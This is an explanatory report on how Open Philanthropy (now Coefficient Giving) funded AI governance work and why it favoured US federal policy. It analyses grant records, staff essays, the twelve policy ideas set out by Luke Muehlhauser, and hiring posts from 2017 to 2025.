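# Why Open Philanthropy concentrated its AI governance funding on Washington after 2022

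## What is Open Philanthropy, and what did it fund in AI governance before ChatGPT?

Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It funds causes including malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and housing policy, and it is the largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Part of that work is on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Open Philanthropy's AI governance programme grew quickly, and its staff prioritised US federal policy over that of any other government. "Washington" here means federal policymaking and the organisations that try to inform or influence it, wherever their offices are. Open Philanthropy had been funding such organisations since at least 2017, so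 any explanation of the later grants must also account for the early ones.

### The donors and the staff

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give it through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and it became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By the time it changed its name, it had helped the couple give over $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Other donors had also begun to follow its advice, giving over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that their money went mostly to global health. The AI governance team advised a few outside philanthropists, but each gave far less to the issue than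 Open Philanthropy did, so the funding concentrated on Washington was mainly Good Ventures' money.

Open Philanthropy's staff chose where that money went. Good Ventures had no employees of its own and relied on Open Philanthropy's research and recommendations, which is why grant announcements describe Open Philanthropy as "recommending" grants rather than paying them. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator finds a possible grantee, consults senior colleagues, typically spends one to three months looking into the case, and then writes it up for managers and leaders to approve or reject. The recommendation then goes to the body that holds the money, which runs its own legal checks. Over 99.5% of the grants that leaders approved internally went on to receive funding, so in practice the internal decision determines whether a grant is funded. Both donors nonetheless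 sit on the company's board of managers, which Tuna chairs, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*.

Open Philanthropy's legal form matters for its policy work. Its founders set it up as a limited liability company, giving up a tax benefit that a private foundation would have had. It said it wanted staff to be free to spend time on recipients other than ordinary tax-exempt charities. Its current network of funding organizations can support projects that involve lobbying.

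### How the programme began

Open Philanthropy started work on AI safety in 2015, when few philanthropists were interested. Its leaders Berger and Oehlsen later recalled in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 its staff estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI" would arrive by 2036. This is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition depends on the size of the effect, not how intelligent the software is, so a few narrow systems would qualify if Russia and the United States used them to automate parts of nuclear command and this accidentally caused a large nuclear war.

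Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky made the early case for the programme in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He was confident that there were useful technical problems to work on, but only "preliminarily" saw considerable scope for analysis of strategy and policy. In 2017 one programme officer was in charge of the whole subject, by his own description in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017). The governance half later went to Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined as a research analyst in 2015 after running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. He held the US policy portfolio until July 2026, when Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, began to take it over, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Muehlhauser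 renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy".

Some other terms need fixing before the argument starts:

- Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them.
- Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models.
- A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that a government with power over them can restrict everyone downstream.
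- A policy window is a limited period in which officials are unusually ready to adopt new policy on a subject.
- Pre-emption is a federal act that overrides or bars state laws on the same subject.
- Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. If another donor would have paid for the same think tank, the impact is small, however good the think tank's work.

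### Sign uncertainty

Muehlhauser set out the programme's reasoning in 2020 in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which opens with an example from nuclear history. In 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation. Carnegie's president arranged for the physicist Ash Carter and his co-authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped draft the Nunn-Lugar Act, and by 2013 the programme under that act had dismantled or eliminated over 7,616 warheads. Muehlhauser offered this as an example of technology governance reducing a catastrophic risk and warned against reading more into it. Still, it is telling that he chose a success in which foundations paid for expertise and the experts reached Congress at the right moment.

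With AI, it was hard to know what to ask Congress for. Muehlhauser wrote about "intermediate goals", changes a funder might pursue now in the hope of a better outcome later. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe could reduce catastrophic risks, but it could also hand the lead to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI development could bring growth and a less zero-sum politics, or it could leave too little time to work out how to manage the technology. In cases like these, he was unsure whether a campaign would succeed and whether success would be good or bad for society in the long run. He called the second doubt "sign uncertainty", after the plus or minus sign in front of an effect.

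In a footnote to the post, Muehlhauser illustrated this with two hypothetical grants of $1 million each, measuring their effects in units of some social benefit.

| | No effect | Gain of 100 units | Loss of 100 units | Expected value | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grant | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Second grant | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |

Expected value is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. For the first grant, that is (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40. For the second, it is (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20. Both grants have a 40% chance of doing good, and the second is twice as likely to help as to harm, but its risk of harm halves its expected value per dollar. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, its expected value would be zero.

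This is a particular problem for Open Philanthropy, which practises what it calls hits-based giving, accepting that many grants will fail for the sake of a few very large successes. If a failed grant also does harm, the loss is more than the money, because the harm offsets some of the good from the successes. Open Philanthropy also compares every opportunity with a minimum return per dollar, though in 2020 it had not settled on that minimum for AI. If the minimum had been one unit per $40,000, the first grant would have passed and the second would have failed. Muehlhauser added that he encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other fields, including technical research on making AI systems behave as intended.

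The same figures suggest why research was attractive, though the footnote doesn't draw that conclusion. If a study could show in advance that the second grant would do harm, the funder would turn it down in that case, and the expected benefit would rise from 20 units back to 40. No real study is that reliable, but even a partial answer is useful when it's unclear whether a grant would help or do harm.

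So the programme paid for research on how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing. It also paid for scholarships, career advice, and training and advice to governments and companies. It backed a few goals that Muehlhauser had come to think would help, such as better methods for gaining high assurance that an advanced AI system is safe, but he said he had no concrete list. In July 2021 he wrote in a personal capacity, in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (lukeprog, 2021), that after hundreds of hours of discussion with other experienced people in the field, he still found very little agreement on which goals would do more good than harm. One of his suggestions was to build credibility over years of service so as to be able to act once the goals became clearer, which is a reason to put people into government before knowing what they should do there.

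A weakness of funding people instead of policies is that advisers and officials eventually recommend something, and it is also uncertain whether their recommendations will help or do harm. This approach postpones the problem and leaves it to people who may know more by then.

### The early grants to Washington

Muehlhauser's post also lists all 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for AI governance up to 2020. He roughly guessed that 22 of them were over 90% devoted to AI governance. Nine of those 22 went to four Washington institutions: four to the Center for a New American Security, three to the Wilson Center, one to the Center for Strategic and International Studies and one to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The earliest of the nine dates from 2017. The list also includes Oxford and several American universities, but no Brussels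 institution. The work Muehlhauser had found helpful included the Wilson Center's AI seminars for congressional staff, executive branch staff and some members of Congress.

Counting grants understates Washington's share of the funding, because one of the nine was for $55 million. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records that it recommended this grant in January 2019, to launch CSET, a think tank on security and emerging technology, and fund it for five years. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* counts it as the largest AI risk recommendation of 2018, the year the decision was made. CSET received two more grants before ChatGPT was released. Open Philanthropy recommended $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38.92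 million over three years. The three grants total $101.9 million. CSET announced the last one as a $42 million increase, about $3 million more than the recorded grant, and put its total funds for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

Open Philanthropy made the founding grant because its staff thought that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race. They expected demands for government action to grow as AI improved, and wanted officials to have good advice when that happened. They saw Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, as someone who could provide it. He had run the US intelligence community's research agency and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. His founding team included former officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department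 of Homeland Security, along with Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst.

In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave its largest AI grant to CSET, a think tank in Washington, though its staff recognized that the think tank could do more harm than good. They worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and so bring on heavy government involvement, especially regulation, which "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". They relied on CSET's leaders to share their caution.

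The Technology Policy Fellowship cost much less and supported individuals. Open Philanthropy took applications until 15 September 2021, and its stated reason was that US government policy would shape the course of AI and biotechnology. Applicants needed no policy experience, but they had to be eligible to work in the United States and willing to live in Washington. Fellows received training and help finding a full-time job in an executive branch office, a congressional office or a think tank. Open Philanthropy suggested CSET as one of the host think tanks. Fellows in Congress would draft legislation and prepare hearings. Open Philanthropy expected them to start in February 2022 and the others in spring or summer.

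Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* reports that all 15 finalists in the first round found a place. The standard stipend in the second round was $105,000, or $70,000 for junior fellows. At the second-round rate, 15 full fellows would cost about $1.9 million a year, including health, relocation and training allowances, which is much less than the CSET grants. Open Philanthropy no longer runs the programme, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service succeeded it.

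Open Philanthropy had a well-funded think tank in Washington and was placing fellows there before ChatGPT appeared. The change after 2022 may therefore have been more in scale and purpose than in place. The early money funded analysis and training at a time when Muehlhauser, who was in charge of it, had no list of laws he wanted passed. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, he recalled this difficulty at the start of *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* and then offered a list (Muehlhauser, 2023).

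## How much of the money went to Washington after 2022?

Between January 2023 and June 2025, Open Philanthropy awarded at least $78 million for AI governance. About $47 million of that, or 61%, went to organisations based in the United States, down from 97% of a much smaller total in 2022. The share that paid for work on US federal policy is less certain. It was between 38% and 85%, depending on how one classifies several of the largest grants, for which Open Philanthropy didn't name a country.

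### How to count the grants

Open Philanthropy filed AI governance and technical safety grants under one heading, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so anyone who wants a governance total has to pick out the grants by hand. The list includes $5.4 million for the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative among small grants for hackathon prizes and benchmarks, which are tests of what AI models can do. The totals in this section cover grants of at least $100,000 for policy research, advocacy or training for policy careers. They exclude technical research and studies of how fast AI is progressing, although policymakers use those studies. The excluded studies include $4.1 million to the research group Epoch AI and $3.6 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Adding those two grants would raise the US share from 61% to 64%. Multi-year grants count in full on the date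 of the award.

Counting grants by the recipient's address is easiest, but it can mislead. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a sister organisation that supports advocacy, gave $110,000 to the Players Philanthropy Fund in Towson, Maryland, for research on AI policy in the EU and Latin America. It also gave $400,000 to Centre for the Governance of AI Inc. in New York, which shares its name with GovAI, a British institute. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a profile compiled from tax returns, lists both grants. It therefore makes sense to count both by where the recipient is based and by which government it hopes to inform. The first count treats all of GovAI's money as British, and reclassifying the New York grant would change the US share by only half a percentage point.

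### The largest recipients

Thirteen organisations received more than $1 million each, and together they account for $73.5 million of the $78.1 million.

| Recipient | Amount | Awarded | Seat | Government the work aims at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI (seven grants) | $12.7m | 2023 to June 2025 | UK | None named |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $11.8m | 2023 | US | US |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | $11.5m | April 2025 | US | None named |
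| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | $8.3m | June 2025 | US | US |
| RAND Corporation | $6.0m | After July 2024 | US | None named |
| Oxford AI Governance Initiative | $5.4m | About early 2025 | UK | None named |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $5.1m | August 2024 | UK | UK |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | $3.0m | About 2024 | US | US |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | $3.0m | About 2024 | US | US |
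| Global Shield | $2.3m | About early 2025 | International | Several |
| SeedAI | $1.6m | About early 2025 | US | US |
| Simon Institute | $1.5m | Undated | Switzerland | International bodies |
| Safe AI Forum | $1.2m | About 2024 | International | Several |

The largest single grant, and the hardest to find, went to the Horizon Institute. Granted AI, a directory built from tax filings, shows that the Good Ventures Foundation gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon succeeded Open Philanthropy's own fellowship programme and places fellows in the same kinds of federal offices and think tanks, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* describes, so the grant clearly counts as Washington funding. Not all of it was for AI, since many of the fellows came from biotechnology, but the filing doesn't show how much was.

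CNAS, a Washington defence think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded before 2020, received its $8.3 million for a programme on AI security and stability, according to Good Ventures' *Grants Database*. Advocacy received less. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records $3 million over two years for ARI, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI. Open Philanthropy recommended the same amount over the same period for the Center for Responsible Innovation, which does policy research and education.

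Four other US recipients received smaller amounts. The Foundation for American Innovation got $552,500 for research and advocacy on AI safety, according to Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy*. It later got another $423,500, which Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant* calls an "exit grant". Such grants cover a recipient's costs for a while as the funder withdraws. The Action Fund gave $400,000 to the Federation of American Scientists and $341,660 to IFP Action, the advocacy arm of the Institute for Progress, for AI policy. The Institute for Security and Technology got $240,597 for work on export controls on AI chips.

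Most of the money that went outside the United States went to Britain. GovAI received $3 million in May 2023 and another $9.7 million between October 2024 and June 2025. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, received $5.1 million in August 2024, according to Good Ventures' list of grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The British total is $24.2 million, or 31% of all the money, including the Oxford initiative, $636,000 for the Tony Blair Institute and $264,666 for an Oxford project on protecting AI systems from cyber theft.

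Organisations based in the EU received $1.1 million, or 1.4%, in two grants. The Talos Network, which trains people for careers in European AI policy, received $662,378. Training for Good received $461,069 for running costs and an EU technology policy fellowship. Open Philanthropy reports giving Good Ancestors $580,236 over two years for advocacy in Australia. The remaining 6% went to three groups that work across borders. Global Shield campaigns on catastrophic risks of all kinds, the Simon Institute in Geneva works with the United Nations and other international bodies, and the Safe AI Forum brings together Chinese and Western scientists. Neither version of the count treats these three groups as American, so the US share is, if anything, too low.

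### Which government was the work for?

About $29.7 million, or 38% of the total, went to organisations that clearly work on US federal policy. Another $11.9 million went to work clearly aimed elsewhere. For the remaining $36.6 million, nearly half of the total, Open Philanthropy named no government, and the recipient's work doesn't show whether the money was aimed at Washington.

RAND is the easiest of these to classify. Open Philanthropy gave it $6 million to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny, formerly of CSET, and he put the money into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. RAND's main office is in California, but it has advised the US government on security since the 1940s. Most readers would therefore count this as Washington money, though Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend it.

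The Washington share of the IAPS grant is less clear. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records $11.5 million over two years for general support, which a recipient can spend on any of its work. It describes IAPS as a think tank focused on AI policy and standards, compute governance, and international governance. Only the last subject extends beyond the United States, and even research on international agreements can serve as advice to American officials on what to negotiate. It seems reasonable to count most of the grant towards Washington, but nobody outside IAPS could say whether the share is 60% or 95%.

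GovAI's grants are even harder to assign to a country. The organization is British, but it researches AI governance in general and trains people who go on to work in many places. Open Philanthropy described it the same way, without naming a country, when it recommended $2.5 million in October 2024. A month later it recommended two more general support grants, for $400,000 and $600,000, in the same terms. Some of this work will have reached officials in London and some in Washington, but the grant records give no basis for dividing the money between the two.

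The table below adds the unclear recipients to the Washington column one at a time, starting with the likeliest.

| Recipients counted as working on Washington | Amount | Share of $78.1m |
|---|---|---|
| Only the clear cases | $29.7m | 38% |
| Also RAND | $35.7m | 46% |
| Also IAPS | $47.2m | 60% |
| Also GovAI | $59.9m | 77% |
| Also both Oxford projects and the Tony Blair Institute | $66.3m | 85% |

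The third row is probably the most accurate. It nearly matches the count by seat because RAND and IAPS are both American. The match is partly luck, though, because GovAI surely does some work that bears on US policy and IAPS surely does some that doesn't, and these errors partly offset each other.

On any of these assumptions, Open Philanthropy gave more for work on policy in Washington after 2022 than for work on any other government. The grants most clearly aimed at Washington total $29.7 million. The UK total would be $24.2 million if every British recipient, including GovAI and the Oxford initiative, worked only on British policy. The EU total is $1.2 million, even with the Maryland grant included.

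### What the records leave out

Several large sums are missing from these figures, and most of them would make the US share higher. In its notice of RAND's $6 million grant, Open Philanthropy mentions earlier support in July 2024 but gives no amount. It also mentions an April 2024 grant to IAPS without giving an amount, so the total includes neither. Horizon's $11.8 million is included only because it appears in the foundation's tax filings. Open Philanthropy published no matching AI grant. Without that money, the US share by seat would be 54% instead of 61%.

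There may be more money of this kind. In 2024, Horizon received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor deposits money and later recommends where it should go, so the tax return lists the fund, not the donor. Nothing in the records connects these payments to Good Ventures, but if they came from there, the US share would be about 65%. Horizon's head, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when a reporter asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

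The Action Fund is another gap. It is a social welfare organisation under US tax law, so it can lobby more freely than a charity, but gifts to it aren't tax deductible. It spent $77.5 million in 2023 and $58.6 million in 2024 across all causes, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. Kindora names the recipients of $16.8 million for a year it labels 2025, but the revenue and spending it lists match ProPublica's figures for 2024. About $3.5 million of that went to AI policy, including $2.9 million to ARI. The ARI payment is probably the same money as the $3 million Open Philanthropy announced, so the total counts it once.

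The other $41.8 million of the Action Fund's 2024 spending has no named recipients. Every recipient Kindora names is in the United States, which suggests that some of this money went to foreign organisations. It could include AI policy funding for other countries, but farm animal welfare, global health and the fund's other causes could easily explain the whole $41.8 million.

Figures for the most recent months are the least reliable because Open Philanthropy publishes some grants late. The database Longterm Wiki lists a $1.9 million exit grant to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, under October 2023. Open Philanthropy listed it alongside grants that followed awards of July 2024, so it seems to have published the grant many months after deciding on it. Published amounts also change. CNAS's 2022 grant for AI governance first appeared as $4.8 million, but Good Ventures'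 page *Center for a New American Security* now gives $5.1 million after an update in April 2024.

The choice of which grant headings to count matters as much as any of this. In June 2025, Good Ventures recorded $25.6 million for BlueDot Impact, a British-founded organisation that runs courses on AI safety and AI policy, under "Global Catastrophic Risks" rather than AI. Counting all of it as British AI governance money would cut the US share, measured by seat, to 46%. That would overcount, because many of BlueDot's students take technical courses, but the grant is larger than any in the table.

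The count above also ends in June 2025, and Coefficient Giving has made many grants since. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million. The 2025 technical grants were twice the governance total for the two and a half years counted above. Coefficient Giving also ran an open call for AI governance projects with a deadline of 25 January 2026. The *Request for Proposals* says that applicants could come from any country, though grants to charities outside the United States might need extra checks, and that a typical grant would be $200,000 to $2 million a year. A large governance round under those terms could raise or lower the US share.

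### Did the US share rise?

CSET's grants account for almost all of the first row below.

| Awarded | US-based recipients | Recipients elsewhere | Total | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | $101.9m | $3.0m | $104.9m | 97% |
| 2022 | $13.8m | $0.4m | $14.3m | 97% |
| 2023 | $13.1m | $3.0m | $16.1m | 81% |
| 2024 to June 2025 | $34.2m | $27.8m | $62.0m | 55% |

The first row includes only the three CSET grants and two GovAI grants. One GovAI grant was $450,000 in 2020, and the other, which Open Philanthropy lists next, was $2.5 million for building up the field. The row leaves out smaller grants from those years to Washington think tanks and to universities, so its 97% is a rough figure. The last row includes several undated grants, but their place in Open Philanthropy's lists suggests that most of them were made in that period.

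2022 is the better year to compare with because its records are fuller. CNAS received the largest grant. The second largest, $2.9 million, was for the Technology Policy Fellowship, though part of it was for biosecurity. Some of the money went to the fellows' hosts, and Open Philanthropy lists two Senate offices, the Pentagon and the federal cybersecurity agency among them. Rethink Priorities, a US research group, received $2.7 million for work on AI governance, and the Wilson Center received $2 million to train policymakers. The only sizeable foreign grant was $444,000 to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank.

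Missing grants are unlikely to explain the fall in the US share from 97% to 61%. Raising the later share to 97% would take about $900 million in unrecorded US grants, which is impossible. Lowering the 2022 share to 61% would take nearly $9 million in unrecorded foreign grants that year, about 19 times the recorded amount, which is very unlikely.

Counting by target gives a less certain answer. Between 76% and 97% of the money in 2022 was for work on Washington, depending mainly on how funding for Rethink Priorities is counted. From 2023 on, the range is 38% to 85%. The share fell from 97% to 85% if all the unclear grants are counted as work on Washington, and from 76% to 38% if none are. It could have risen only if nearly all the unclear money after 2022 was for Washington and nearly none of it was in 2022.

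Counting CSET's grants when they were spent favours the view that Washington kept its place, because CSET received its money before ChatGPT's release but spent much of it afterwards. If it spent its two largest grants evenly, about $31.5 million was spent in 2023 and 2024, covering the last year of the five-year founding grant and 19 months of the three-year grant from August 2021. Adding this to the later period raises the US share, counted by where grantees are based, to 72%, which is still well below 97%. The adjustment is generous because some of the newer grants will also be spent after June 2025.

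Whether the total rose depends on the starting point. The recorded grants average $31 million a year from January 2023 to June 2025, more than double the $14.3 million of 2022. But that is below the average of $35 million a year from 2019 to 2021, because no later grant came near CSET's in size. The number of organisations with substantial funding did grow. US-based groups received $13.8 million in 2022 and an average of $19 million a year afterwards, while funding for groups based elsewhere rose from $0.4 million to an average of $12 million a year.

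Open Philanthropy already favoured Washington heavily before ChatGPT, so the published grants don't support the idea that it turned there afterwards. It then gave more money to more organisations in Washington, while its funding in Britain grew faster, from almost nothing. The question is why it kept its preference for Washington as the programme grew, even though staff now had several governments to choose from.

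## What reasons did Open Philanthropy give as Washington took up AI in 2023?

Open Philanthropy seems never to have announced a decision to concentrate its AI governance funding on Washington. Its staff gave reasons for putting US policy first in various blog posts, an interview, job adverts and essays between 2023 and 2025. The fullest argument comes from the head of the governance programme, who made clear that he was giving only his own views. The job adverts are official but contain little argument for the priority they state. The organisation's two most senior people did not set out their principles for AI policy until 2025.

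### From caution to a list of policies

On 24 February 2023, twelve weeks after ChatGPT's release, Karnofsky published *How major governments can help with the most important century* on Cold Takes, his personal blog. He was "honestly nervous" about most of the ways governments might get involved in AI at that point. He thought that nobody knew enough about the situations ahead, and that governments find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense. He also feared that officials would adopt what he called the competition frame, in which a country must build powerful AI before its rivals do. They might then neglect the caution frame, in which AI could endanger everyone at once and countries should consider cooperating.

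Karnofsky's suggestions were modest. He wanted governments to hire and educate people who could weigh both frames, and to gather intelligence on the state of AI in other countries. They could also fund safety research through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which together spend over $10 billion a year. In a footnote, he wrote that he was "centrally thinking of the US", without arguing for that focus, though he thought other governments with geopolitical weight or major AI projects could have similar effects. A funder who followed his advice would have kept paying for analysis and training in Washington, as Open Philanthropy already did, and been slow to lobby for new rules.

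Less than eight weeks later, on 17 April, Muehlhauser published his twelve ideas for US policy on Open Philanthropy's website. Although he ran its AI governance grantmaking, he presented the ideas as his own tentative opinions, not the organisation's. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) reprints the list under the same disclaimer. He was also not speaking for Anthropic, a frontier AI company on whose board he sat without pay or shares. The disclosure matters because some of his ideas would have required companies like Anthropic to hold a licence.

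Muehlhauser wrote that much had changed since his 2020 post, in which he had found it hard to name any policy goal that would clearly help. He didn't list the changes, but he mentioned that many people had been asking him for policy ideas after the recent advances in AI. Although he thought the United States generally over-regulates, he favoured ambitious rules for AI because half of the experts who had answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction. This argument would support a law in Brussels as well as one in Washington.

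The twelve ideas fall into four groups.

| What the policy would act on | Muehlhauser's ideas |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Security features built into advanced chips; tracking of those chips, with licences for large clusters; ways to shut down clusters and training runs quickly |
| Frontier models | Export controls on the models; licences to develop them; strict information security; safety testing, partly by independent auditors |
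| Government research spending | Money for selected kinds of safety and evaluation research; money for defensive information security |
| Companies' legal duties and protections | Permission under antitrust law to collaborate on safety; reporting of AI incidents; clearer liability for harm |

The first two groups depend on each other. If the government didn't track chips, a developer could train a model on undeclared computers, and the government could hardly enforce security rules for frontier models without knowing who was training them. Together, the seven ideas amount to much of a licensing system, which would have the most effect in a country with frontier companies to license. Muehlhauser came close to this conclusion in his first footnote, where he explained why he had written about the United States, though he didn't draw it from the list itself.

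He thought many of the policies would plausibly be good elsewhere too, but he gave three reasons for starting with the US. It was "plausibly the most important jurisdiction" because the leading companies were there. Many other countries sometimes followed its example. And he knew "much less about politics and policymaking in other countries".

The last reason concerns Muehlhauser's knowledge rather than the merits of Washington. It's a sensible reason for one person to write about one country, since bad advice on European politics could do harm. It's a weaker reason for an organisation to fund mainly one country, because an organisation can hire people who know Brussels or London. This reliance on existing knowledge can also sustain itself, because a programme that has funded Washington for years knows more people and hears of more projects there, and finds its next American grant easier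 to judge.

Muehlhauser explained the second reason in his fifth footnote, which covers policies he had deliberately left out, including new international agreements or institutions. He believed that the world needed global regulation, but he hadn't seen a proposal that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He guessed that the United States could adopt an effective policy first and then persuade other influential countries to join. His model was the US export controls of October 2022, which restricted sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

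If this is right, money spent in Washington also buys some chance of a global rule, which makes it worth more than the same money spent in a country that others don't follow. But the footnote relies on a single precedent, which was six months old when he wrote. That precedent also concerned a trade in which American technology gave Washington leverage over foreign suppliers. A rule on safety testing gives it no comparable leverage over a foreign government, so Washington would have to rely more on persuasion.

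Other omissions show how his aims differed from those of people who simply wanted America to win at AI. A year earlier he had weakly favoured chip subsidies and public funding for AI research. By April 2023 he weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because they might bring powerful AI sooner. He doubted the value of a national research cloud for similar reasons. He therefore saw work in Washington mostly as a way to control what American companies built, and only in small part as a way to help them build it.

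The list drew objections at once. Lizka (2023) reposted it as *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with limited resources. A reader there copied in a response from the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen saw the chip security features as a proposal for "a complete surveillance society", at least for computers, and predicted that they would drive activity underground. He objected that nobody had modelled the fears behind the list and opposed making suppliers of a general-purpose technology liable for harm. He also asked why Muehlhauser wanted so many regulations while leaving existing government support for AI alone.

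Muehlhauser answered only part of that last question in his footnote on subsidies, where he doubted new subsidies but didn't propose ending the old ones. The surveillance objection is more serious because, if Cowen is right, a successful campaign for the list would do harm. Uncertainty about whether an intervention would do good or harm had also held Muehlhauser back in 2020. He acknowledged that any of the ideas might turn out to be harmful on closer study, and that none had received enough scrutiny or was ready to implement. Another reader of the forum asked whether Open Philanthropy planned to share any of its reasoning, and nobody in the thread replied.

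By the summer Karnofsky had moved somewhat towards the same policies. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy, published an interview with him on 31 July, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He still thought governments should mostly avoid committing to particular rules. But when Wiblin asked what he would tell a senior White House official who wanted to act, his top suggestions were licensing very large training runs and tightening policies already under way, such as export controls.

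He compared training a frontier model to developing a drug, a long and expensive process that a government can know about and supervise. At first a company might only have to report what it was doing. Once good tests existed, it might have to show that its models were safe in order to keep its licence. This addressed his worry about rigid rules, because officials could set up the system before deciding all of its conditions. He didn't want the government to have arbitrary powers to seize or use models, which he thought could be destabilising.

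His change of mind is weaker support for the twelve ideas than it may seem. He had formed his view by talking with people who worked on policy recommendations, so he wasn't an independent judge of them, and his wife was the president of Anthropic. He also no longer controlled the grants. By October 2023 Open Philanthropy's AI teams had stopped reporting to him, as Muehlhauser explained in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session for job applicants (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023).

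### The autumn 2023 hiring round

Open Philanthropy stated a preference for US policy when it advertised more than 20 jobs on 29 September 2023. The announcement, Coefficient Giving's *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023), attributed an increase in funding opportunities to a "global boom of interest in AI risk", which meant a rise in interest everywhere and not just in Washington.

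Open Philanthropy said on the job page that its AI governance programme aimed to distribute more than $100 million a year. It advertised three kinds of post. A generalist would investigate grants of all sorts, and a specialist in technical governance would fund work on matters such as chip security and model testing. The third post was for US policy advocacy, which Open Philanthropy said it had made a distinct role "due to its high priority".

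The advocacy hire would live in Washington, lead the strategy and later recruit a team. Open Philanthropy expected this person to direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year, and possibly substantially more later if the results seemed good. The work could include making grants, working with lobbyists and coordinating media campaigns. A seasoned Washington professional with a record of changing policy could qualify with little professional experience of AI, provided they knew the arguments about catastrophic risk.

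Further down, the page listed nine subjects in which a generalist could choose to specialise, including EU policy, UK policy, China, international governance, law and biosecurity. The list also included the development of US policy, which Open Philanthropy described in almost the same words as its European equivalents, as finding changes that would matter and could pass, then working them out in detail. The page therefore puts research on American policy roughly level with research on European policy. The United States had a post of its own only in advocacy, meaning the attempt to get policies adopted.

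The page is therefore good evidence that Open Philanthropy preferred Washington, but not of why. It didn't explain why US advocacy was a high priority, or why advocacy in Brussels, where legislators were finishing a law on AI, was not. Open Philanthropy did suggest what the new hire might advocate, giving Muehlhauser's "tentative policy ideas" as an example of options that were both important and achievable. A list that was one employee's own in April was thus an example in an official job description by September. This was the closest Open Philanthropy came in 2023 to adopting his reasoning, and it fell well short of endorsing the first footnote.

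In the October session with Cotra and colleagues, someone asked whether the team would hire a person who disagreed with policies its grantees promoted, such as strong restrictions on open-source AI. Muehlhauser answered that the grantees held many different and sometimes contradictory opinions, and that he had meant the word "tentative" in his title. But he added that the team held some policy intuitions more confidently than others, and that a candidate who rejected the overall approach without a persuasive alternative might not fit.

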